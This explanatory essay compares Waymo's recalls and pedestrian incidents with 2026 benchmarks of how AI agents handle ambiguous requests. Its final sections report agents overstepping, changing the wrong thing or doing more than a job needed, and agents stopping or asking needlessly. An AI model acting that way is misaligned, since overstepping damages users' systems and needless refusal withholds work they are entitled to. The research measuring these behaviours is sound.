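On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. One concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, and the other closed freeway lanes. Each appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's fleet, across its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Such a recall usually means a software update, so the cars stay in service.

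The hand-control recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the accounts suggest that the car stopped when the officer told it to, lost sight of the officer, and drove on as if the order had ended.

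If so, the car recognised the gesture and treated the officer's order as binding, but misjudged how long it lasted. A raised palm means "stay there until I tell you otherwise", and it still applies when a van passes between the officer and the car. Software that bases each decision mainly on what its sensors detect at that moment can stop following the order when the van blocks its view of the officer.

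Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The update is meant to make them respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency staff at intersections. A good test would hide the officer from the car for several seconds while the traffic light is green, and check that the car stays where it is.

The car can't wait forever, though. The officer may have walked away because the lights are working again, and a car that still obeys the officer's last signal would block the junction. It needs another sign that the order no longer applies, such as the cars beside it moving off or normal traffic resuming in every direction. This is also a good time to ask a human for help, because the car is already stopped.

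We can't judge from a single reported collision how well Waymo's cars generally follow hand signals. We would need to know how many hand-controlled intersections they pass through and how often they make a mistake without hitting anything.

### The police road block and the closed lanes

California drivers sometimes encounter a *traffic break*, or rolling road block. One or more California Highway Patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass while other officers clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first saw one, but the patrol cars' movement and lights made it clear enough that he should slow down and stay behind them, so he did.

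In November 2026, a Waymo robotaxi tried to pass a police blockade on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area, where officers had closed lanes to clear debris and traffic was waiting behind them. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a video in which the car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates. The officers closed the gap, and the car went back into line. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Potter dates the incident to Friday 6 November, but Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, says it happened the following Tuesday, which fits Rivers's account better.

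The video can't show which part of the task failed. The software may have treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles, recognized them as police but not treated their weaving as an order, or treated the gap as permission to go. Each failure would need a different fix. Better gesture recognition wouldn't help with any of them, because the officers gave their order with their cars.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles soon banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department said, in an explanation Rivers quotes, that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones where people were working. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) instead attributes the order to the road block incident.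 After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway trips across the country.

The closed-lane recall concerns the same problem. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce how often its cars encountered such lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. None of the 11 incidents involved a collision or an injury. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix in late November, so for now it is keeping its cars off freeways.

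It was also the second such recall in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Signs and cones should be easier to follow than an officer's hand, because they don't move, aren't meant for someone else, and don't require the car to interpret a person.

Hogan expects Waymo to solve these problems one at a time, "recall by recall". The cars failed again at closed lanes within days of an update, which gives some reason for doubt. The Phoenix closures were also planned, so in principle someone could have sent them to the cars as map data, which isn't possible for an officer who steps into a junction after a crash.

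### What remote helpers can do

Robotaxi companies have staff who can view a car's camera feeds, advise the car when its software has low confidence, and talk to people near it. They are most useful for judging whether someone has the authority to direct the car, because a person can usually tell a police officer from a prankster and can ask the officer what to do.

Police used this link in San Bruno, California, after a Waymo made an illegal U-turn, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The car pulled over for the patrol car's lights and siren, and the officers spoke to a remote Waymo representative through its two-way communication system. They couldn't issue a ticket because the form had no provision for a car without a driver. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a "notice of noncompliance" instead, under rules described in KTVU's *Autonomous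 vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Police can use the notices to report a car that ignores an officer, but only after the event.

Remote help is too slow for a moving car. If a helper takes ten seconds to look at the scene and answer, a car at 30 kilometres an hour travels 83 metres in that time, and one at 105 kilometres an hour travels about 290 metres. The car therefore has to recognise by itself that something is wrong and slow down or stop before it asks. The Waymo on Interstate 280 would have had time to ask if it had waited behind the patrol cars. But stopping to ask on an open freeway can cause a crash.

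Demand for help can also rise suddenly. If a power cut knocks out traffic lights across a city, many cars could be waiting for an answer at once, just when officers most need traffic to follow their hand signals.

A helper can't settle every conflict between orders either. Hogan asks what happens if police direct a robotaxi down a detour that leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The freeway ban has made that a practical question for Waymo's cars in California. Obeying the officer would break the regulator's order, and refusing could block the detour for everyone behind. The company can decide in advance which order its cars should follow, but it would need the police and the regulator to agree.

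## What has happened between robotaxis and pedestrians on real streets?

Most pedestrians come to a crosswalk and wait to see what a robotaxi does, without ever giving it an order. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for the Washington Post, tried this more than 20 times at a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. Each time, he took one step off the kerb, stopped, and watched the approaching Waymo. The Waymos stopped for him about three times in ten.

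### One foot in the crosswalk

Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes much of Fowler's account, which the Post published in December 2024. He tried crossing in heavy and light traffic, with other people, and with one foot stuck out. The cars stopped only some of the time in each case, and he couldn't work out why, though darting out into the street did make a car stop.

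About 20 attempts is a small sample, so the true yielding rate at that crosswalk could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Human drivers in Milwaukee yielded 16% of the time, so Waymo's cars may have done no worse than people would have. But Milwaukee is a different city, and a fair comparison would need data on how often human drivers yield at Fowler's crosswalk.

Waymo answered that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, because some people near a crosswalk are only waiting for someone. The cars also consider the speed and distance of other vehicles, and might not stop if the cars beside them don't yield. That last rule is plausibly for safety, because on a road with several lanes, a stopped car can encourage a pedestrian to walk in front of another car that isn't stopping. Waymo did not admit to breaking any law, but acknowledged that its cars could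 interact better with pedestrians.

Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts. He describes stepping onto the white stripes, looking at the car and waiting, only for it to "zip right past" (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). Under the state's vehicle code, Waymo could argue that the duty to yield doesn't apply yet, because a man standing still has not begun to cross. But the code also requires drivers to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk, which is harder to reconcile with a car passing him at speed.

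Stopping for everyone near a kerb would have drawbacks too. In Denver in August 2026, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Passengers also lose time whenever the car stops for someone who is waiting for a bus.

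These drawbacks justify driving past people on the pavement better than they justify driving past Fowler, who was already on the road. Phil Koopman, who researches AV safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo's cars should stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the roadway in a marked crosswalk. He suggests this might also encourage human drivers to stop.

### Why a careful pedestrian looks like a bystander

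Suppose, using invented numbers, 100 people each put a foot on a crosswalk as a car approaches. Forty keep walking, 40 want to cross but wait to see whether the car will stop, and 20 are waiting for a friend or a taxi. Software that looks for forward motion will pick out the 40 who keep walking. The other 60 stand still, although 40 of them also want to cross.

If the car keeps going, nearly all of those 60 stay put, so a forecast that they won't cross is right. If the car brakes, about 40 of them walk. Fowler chose to act like one of these 40 on every attempt. Each time a car passed him, he stayed put, so anyone checking a forecast of "will not cross" against what he did would mark it correct.

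The simple cost formula for yielding doesn't fix this. It penalizes the car for driving on only when the person crosses in front of it, so making someone wait adds no penalty, however long she waits. A planner following the formula would have more reason to stop for a person who darts out than for one who checks first, which is close to what Fowler found. To let careful people cross, the planner needs either a separate duty to yield or a penalty for making them wait.

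Waymo's software may work differently. It may correctly estimate that a person like Fowler wants to cross, and the planner may still have the car go first. A pedestrian at the kerb couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### More assertive cars

A year after Fowler's column, Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo had been making its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, told her the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

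Much of the article is about other drivers, but one pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, said a Waymo caught him off guard in a crosswalk when it started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of the car.

The car did let Schreiber go first. Pulling away promptly behind a pedestrian who walks steadily across saves a second or two and may do no harm. But it leaves less room for someone who drops something or turns back, and a pedestrian who expects the car to move off early has more reason to hesitate before stepping out.

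Elayan and Kontar found something similar in their video from Washington, D.C. They measured how many seconds apart a pedestrian and a car reached the point where they came closest. Per vehicle, AVs had more gaps of less than 5 seconds than human drivers did, which suggests that the AVs passed more closely behind people. But the AVs also kept a longer time to collision while approaching pedestrians. They seem to have been cautious before the person crossed and quick to go afterwards.

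AVs were also involved in 9 of the 23 hesitation cases from the same video, which Elayan and Kontar find worrying because so few of the vehicles were automated. The dataset has 28 AV identification numbers, and half of those AVs appear for only part of the route. But we can't tell whether people hesitate more often in front of AVs without knowing how many pedestrians each type of vehicle met.

The explanation that AVs gave pedestrians fewer visible signs of slowing is uncertain too. According to one part of the paper, AVs generally begin to slow earlier than human drivers as they approach pedestrians, but according to its discussion of hesitation, human drivers often slow earlier. Both could be true if AVs began early but braked so gently that people didn't notice, while human drivers braked harder near the crosswalk. The paper's maps of braking fit this reading, as they show AVs slowing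 smoothly along the curve of the turn and human drivers braking more sharply, often close to where people cross.

All the AVs in the dataset were turning left on the same route at intersections with traffic lights. Fowler stood in front of oncoming cars and most of them drove past him, so his account doesn't suggest that gentle braking was the problem.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to the report, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign at about 8:30 a.m. The girl got out of the last one and hurried into the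 road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before hitting her (Newswav, *Waymo hits child near California elementary school in latest mishap*). The company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. Riggs, who directs an autonomous vehicle research initiative at the University of San Francisco, points out that many human drivers exceed the limit in school zones and that a faster car would have hurt her more (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

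The SUV hid this girl until she was almost in the car's path, so nobody could have inferred her intention from her posture or gaze. The car could only have inferred from the school, the hour and the line of stopped cars that some child might run out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was careful enough so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

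A small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance takes the same amount off the *square* of a car's speed, whatever speed it starts from. On Waymo's figures, the braking took off at least

17² − 6² = 253

For a car starting at 15 miles an hour, the square of the speed is only 15² = 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her. The limit had been 15 until about 40 feet before the point of impact. This calculation assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from the slower car, and it doesn't show that the Waymo broke a rule. But if Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver gives both drivers the same starting speed, it leaves out the possibility that a careful parent who knew the street would have been driving more slowly.

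The NTSB has not published a probable cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the crash as under investigation in April 2026.

### The toddler in Noe Valley

On Friday 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo had been waiting at a stop sign and, by Fisher's account, began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. Fisher ran forward with her stroller and put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away.

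Waymo disputes this. It says the sensors had detected both father and daughter, and that the car had already stopped when he put the stroller in front of it. Fisher agrees that the car seemed to have detected them, because it displayed its pedestrian-yield signal, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop.

The main disagreement is therefore about timing, which the car's recordings could settle. Fisher and others reported the incident to Waymo, the police and the city, but no agency has published a finding.

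Even if Waymo is right about the timing, Fisher's reaction was reasonable. A car that has just pulled away from a stop sign is probably moving slowly, and at 5 miles an hour it can brake to a stop in about half a metre, so 4 metres could be a comfortable margin for the software. But Fisher had a child on the ground, and he saw a car that had been standing still and was now coming towards her. The display showed that the car had detected them, but as the simulator experiments showed, a yielding light doesn't guarantee that the car will stop. Waymo said afterwards that it was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to pedestrians.

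### How often do robotaxis injure pedestrians?

Researchers compare robotaxis with human drivers by crashes per mile driven. The comparison is difficult because companies must report far more of their crashes than human drivers report of theirs. Until June 2025, NHTSA required AV companies to report even trivial contact. Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, and more than half of all crashes.

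To deal with this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the AV companies' reports for July 2021 to December 2024. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving, they had 736 crashes. They kept a crash only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that a reasonable person would have told the police about it. That left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

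Those 64 crashes happened over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The study provides much less evidence about pedestrians. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo touching a pedestrian, and at the human rate there would have been about four. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 97% fewer such crashes than human drivers to 69% more. The filter also greatly affects the pedestrian count, since across all the companies, the researchers judged 33 of 39 pedestrian crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report.

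Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It counts every crash in which something touched the Waymo and someone reported an injury, regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports in the counties where the cars operate. Waymo raises this benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

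| | IIHS study | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period ends | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271 million |
| Pedestrian crashes counted | Police-reportable | Any reported injury |
| Waymo's pedestrian crashes | 1 | 7 |
| Expected at the human rate | 4 | 93 |
| Difference | 76% fewer (could be chance) | 93% fewer |

Chance can't explain the gap, even though seven is small. A standard 95% interval for a count of seven runs from about 3 to 14, far below 93.

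The benchmark is more open to dispute. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have about 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, four times the IIHS rate for all police-reported pedestrian crashes. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 23 such crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so Waymo's seven would be a reduction of about 70%. That probably understates the reduction, because the IIHS benchmark covers whole urban areas. Its San Francisco figure includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars did not operate, and a car in a dense city centre passes far more pedestrians per mile. The true reduction is likely to be closer to Waymo's figure, but how close depends on Waymo's adjustments for location and unreported crashes.

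The same problem affects the figures for San Francisco as a whole. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS study found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

Both comparisons use an average for human drivers that includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a vehicle "safe". They could also compare only Waymo with human drivers, because no other company publishes enough mileage data. Robotaxis in general have a worse record than Waymo. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies' driverless programmes later shut down.

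The figures help with one part of the dispute about Fowler's crosswalk, whether stopping for pedestrians often causes rear-end collisions. If it did, other vehicles should run into Waymo's cars unusually often. In the IIHS study, they hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Rear-end crashes still account for 88 of the roughly 180 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, according to the company, regardless of which vehicle hit the other.

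The crash data can't yet show whether more assertive driving has made Waymo's cars more dangerous to pedestrians. Quartz (2026) reports the same 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes through March 2026, over just more than 220 million miles. At the average rate so far, the next 50 million miles would produce one or two pedestrian injury crashes. If assertive driving doubled the risk, there would be two or three, too small a difference to tell from chance.

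### Why a low injury rate doesn't show that the car understood

An injury rate measures the outcomes of encounters, and those outcomes depend on the pedestrian as well as the car. Nobody was hurt when the Waymos passed Fowler, so those passes counted as injury-free mileage, and the injury rate was the same as it would have been if every car had stopped for him.

The number of encounters makes it even harder to judge from injuries how well the software infers intent. Suppose that Waymo's cars meet one hesitant pedestrian every ten miles, which would be 27 million over the period. If the software misjudged what 1% of them wanted, it would have made about 270,000 mistakes, and if it misjudged 30%, about 8 million. Seven injuries are compatible with either figure, because after most mistakes the person waits or the car brakes in time. Fast braking and low speeds can keep people safe even when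 a car is poor at working out what they want.

A crash can also happen without any mistake about intention. In August 2026, a vehicle in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Waymo, and the pedestrian died, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. Better intent prediction would not have helped there, and it would hardly have helped in Santa Monica. (The Dallas crash is not in Waymo's comparison, which ends in June and does not cover that city.)

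Anecdotes have the opposite weakness. Fowler's test shows that Waymo's cars sometimes drove past a person standing in a crosswalk, which Waymo did not deny, but it doesn't show why. The software may have misclassified him as a bystander. It may have correctly predicted that he wanted to cross, but planned on the assumption that he would wait. Or it may have avoided stopping because the car in the next lane wasn't slowing. Only the first would be a mistake about his intention. Better prediction would not change the other two, which would be choices about who should go first.

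Anecdotes also don't show how common a problem is. People who have a frightening moment with a robotaxi may call a newspaper, while those who cross without incident have nothing to report. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that a CNN investigation in June 2026 found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Close calls can reveal faults before anyone is hurt, but we can't calculate their rate without knowing how many encounters went smoothly.

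Fowler's method could show how often robotaxis and human drivers each yield to a person who waits. Volunteers would step into a sample of crosswalks in the same way each time and record how both responded. They would still need the cars' internal forecasts to find out whether a robotaxi that drove past had misjudged what the person wanted.

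## How should intent inference in general-purpose agents be tested?

A general-purpose agent's misjudgments are easier to identify than a robotaxi's. Testers decide in advance what the user wants, give the agent a request that leaves part of it out, and read every command the agent runs. Research groups published several such tests in 2026. In most of them, agents often acted on a guess when asking a question could have resolved the ambiguity.

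### Where the comparison with a driverless car holds

The user who asked an agent to clear out a project folder and then wrote "hm, the March ones too?" resembles the woman with one foot in the road in three ways. The agent can't observe what the user wants. Deleting the files or keeping them could be a serious mistake. The user also reacts to what the agent does. If the agent lists the March files again with their dates, the user may notice that one of them is a final version. If it deletes them at once, the user may have to restore a backup and never trust it with files again.

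Unlike the car, the agent can usually ask and wait for a reply, but it also faces far more possible goals. The woman either wants to cross or doesn't, while a user with ten old files might want to clear out any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of them. "Clear out" could also mean delete or archive, so nobody can collect thousands of recorded examples of each possible goal.

We can therefore learn little about agents from the accuracy figures in road research. The test designs apply better, because both fields have to score a machine that must guess what a person wants while its own behaviour affects what the person does.

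### Acting, asking or holding back

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the user wants a file deleted. The penalties, also invented, are 100 for a wrong deletion, 5 for wrongly keeping the file, and 1 for asking a question, because it interrupts the user.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the file | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| Keep the file | 0.8 × 5 | 4 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |

Asking is clearly best here. If the agent assigns probability *p* to the user wanting the file gone, the expected loss is 100(1 − *p*) for deleting it and 5*p* for keeping it. Keeping the file has a lower expected loss than asking when *p* is below 0.2, and deleting it has a lower expected loss than asking when *p* is above 0.99.

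The best choice also depends on the penalty for asking a question. At 80% certainty, if the penalty is more than 4, the agent should leave the file alone and carry on without asking. The penalty might be that high if the user is asleep and a night's work would have to wait. If it is more than about 4.8, asking isn't the best choice at any level of certainty.

Asking can also become unnecessary when a mistake would do less harm. If the agent can move the file to a bin that keeps it for a month, the harm from a wrong deletion might be only 2. The expected harm of deleting falls to 0.4, so the agent should go ahead, even though it is no more confident than before. An agent that asks whenever its confidence drops below a fixed level would get one of these two cases wrong.

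Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this reasoning into a rule for language models. The value of a question is

value of information = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The agent asks only if this exceeds the penalty for asking. In the file example, the best choice without asking has a value of −4 and a truthful answer raises it to 0, so the answer is worth 4. Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the models had to estimate the probabilities of what the user wanted and how the user would reply, and the rule can't correct for overconfident estimates.

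*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no information value if the answer would not change the agent's belief, its permission to act, or the value of its next action. For example, an agent learns nothing by asking "Are you sure?" if the user always says yes.

The file example assumed a truthful answer. Suppose that a user who wants to keep the file says yes by mistake with probability *e*. Asking then has an expected loss of 1 + 20*e*, which is higher than that of keeping the file once *e* exceeds 15%. Error rates that high could easily occur. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those approvals may be correct, but if a tired user approved 93% of prompts without reading them, asking would have an expected loss of about 20, as much as deleting the file without asking.

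Acting can also provide information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this in its calculation when the user can correct what the agent has done. An agent that moves the file to the bin and tells the user is similar to a car that brakes early and watches the pedestrian, but this only works if the user reads the message before the bin is emptied.

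### Do agents ask when something is missing?

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old branches of code or silencing an alert. Each job has 32 versions of the request, 2,208 in total, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name the target, and how much damage a mistake would do. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across all 32. The agents could act without confirmation, and a program compared the system before and after each run.

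Each agent combines a model with a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. The table gives shares of all runs. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the job needed.

| Model and harness | Asked | Did only what was intended | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
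| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

DeepSeek-v4 completed the most jobs correctly but also overstepped the most, because it nearly always acted. When the agents acted, they overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. (The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, which is inconsistent with the table.) Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in one harness as in the other, so testing the model alone would miss much of what determines whether an agent asks the user a question.

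Clarifying questions became steadily more common as the target became less certain, but not as the intended action became vaguer. Across the four levels of vagueness, Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and then 50% of runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is missing, the agent can ask a question with a definite answer, such as which of three branches the user means, but when the intention is vague, it has nothing specific to ask about. This is plausible, but the vaguer requests also contained more signs that the system was in live use, so vagueness wasn't the only thing that changed.

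The potential damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread and be irreversible. In the file example, asking is best over a wider range when a wrong deletion would do more harm, so a sensible agent should have asked more often when the potential damage was greater.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, compared different kinds of gaps in requests. They took complete requests for 48 tasks and made versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version, including the complete one, three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept to the rules. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so to estimate what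 answers would have achieved, they replaced each run in which an agent asked a question with the same agent's average result on the complete request.

| What the request lacked | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
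| Rules ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The gains are small mainly because the agents seldom asked. With three of the harnesses, the agents asked questions in about 10% of runs with gaps, and with the fourth in 27%. The estimates are also optimistic, since they assume that the user's answer restores everything missing.

The zero in the last row comes from tasks where the rules were missing from the instructions. Agents finished as many of these tasks as they did with complete instructions, but they broke an unstated rule every time. A new employee might have broken some of those rules too, so this row is better evidence that users should state their rules than that agents are poor at inferring them.

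Agents can also state an assumption and carry on. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions given to three *deep research agents*, which search the web and write long reports. Most of the time the agents showed no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and wrote the report anyway. In three of four conditions, those reports lost more quality than the ones in which the agent hadn't noticed. Perhaps agents notice only the worst gaps, so the comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, but it also gives no reason to treat a stated assumption as a substitute for asking a question.

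### Count needless stops as well as wrong actions

An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts only wrong actions, as would a robotaxi that never moved.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask about the other. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. An agent that decides at random whether to act would score at most 25% on average.

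The average across 17 models was 45.7%. The models were right in 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should have stopped. As with Ji and colleagues' agents, the stakes hardly affected them. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only asked for a report.

The two best models had almost the same score but made opposite mistakes:

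| | Pairs correct | Should act | Should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 76.5% | 79.0% |

If every failure to stop carried a penalty of 100 and every failure to act a penalty of 5, Gemini's mistakes would average about 35 penalty points per pair and Claude's about 22. The ranking therefore depends on penalties that the paired score leaves out. The test also counts either a refusal or a question as a correct stop, although in the file example keeping the file carries four times the penalty of asking.

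Tests should also count needless questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks that models could usually do, then ran models on the altered tasks to see whether the deletion mattered. They call an altered task *outcome-critical* if every run failed, *divergent* if the results varied, and *benign* if every run succeeded. A question about a benign gap wastes the user's time.

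On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked the user questions in 97% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73%. Being able to ask raised both models' success rates by 32 percentage points, but Sonnet was more efficient because it asked fewer questions. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet missed that opportunity, asking in only 11% of runs, and its success rate did not improve.

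Sonnet did ask fewer questions when told that the user was busy. When told that the user was sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and its progress rose by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added about 0.06 points each, less than half the average gain per question with the busy executive.

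A strict limit on questions can have a similar effect. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang (2026) allowed eight models between one and three questions in customer-service tasks. This cut the burden on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. The burden measure adds a penalty for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking, so an agent can't lower it much by packing five questions into one message.

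### Did the question get at what mattered?

Counting an agent's questions doesn't show whether it asked about the right thing. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 planning tasks in which an operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one task, the agent arranges rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a *twin* of the first.

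They measure how much each fact matters by its *regret*:

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

Regret is the worst loss that an agent risks if it doesn't know the fact and chooses the safest plan. A twin has zero regret because the same plan is best whatever the fact is. A program that solves the planning problem exactly can calculate regret, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking.

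Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered, only slightly more than the 32% to 41% of the twins they uncovered. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they received all the facts at the start. The models could evidently plan when they had the facts, but were poor at choosing what to ask.

One rule makes the test harder than real work. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "Any other constraints?" reveals nothing. A real dispatcher would probably answer that question, and a sensible colleague might ask it first. The rule lowers the share of facts that agents find, but it doesn't explain why they found nearly as many twins as useful facts.

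The agent also has to make good use of the answers. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested language models on planning puzzles in which a user had told a robot only some of their goals. The models saw the plan the user expected the robot to follow and had to name all of the user's goals. None asked a question unprompted, but the prompt told them to give an answer, so this is weak evidence of how they would treat a real user.

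When the researchers told the models to ask first, the results were mixed. In a block-stacking puzzle, the share of fully correct answers from Google's Gemma rose from 13% to 42%. In a puzzle about planetary rovers, the share from Alibaba's Qwen fell from 52% to 37%. When Qwen asked first, 34% of its rover answers included goals that the user didn't have, up from 5%. Another language model played the user, and some of its replies were wrong. One described the robot's incomplete list of goals as exhaustive.

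### Test with a user who reacts

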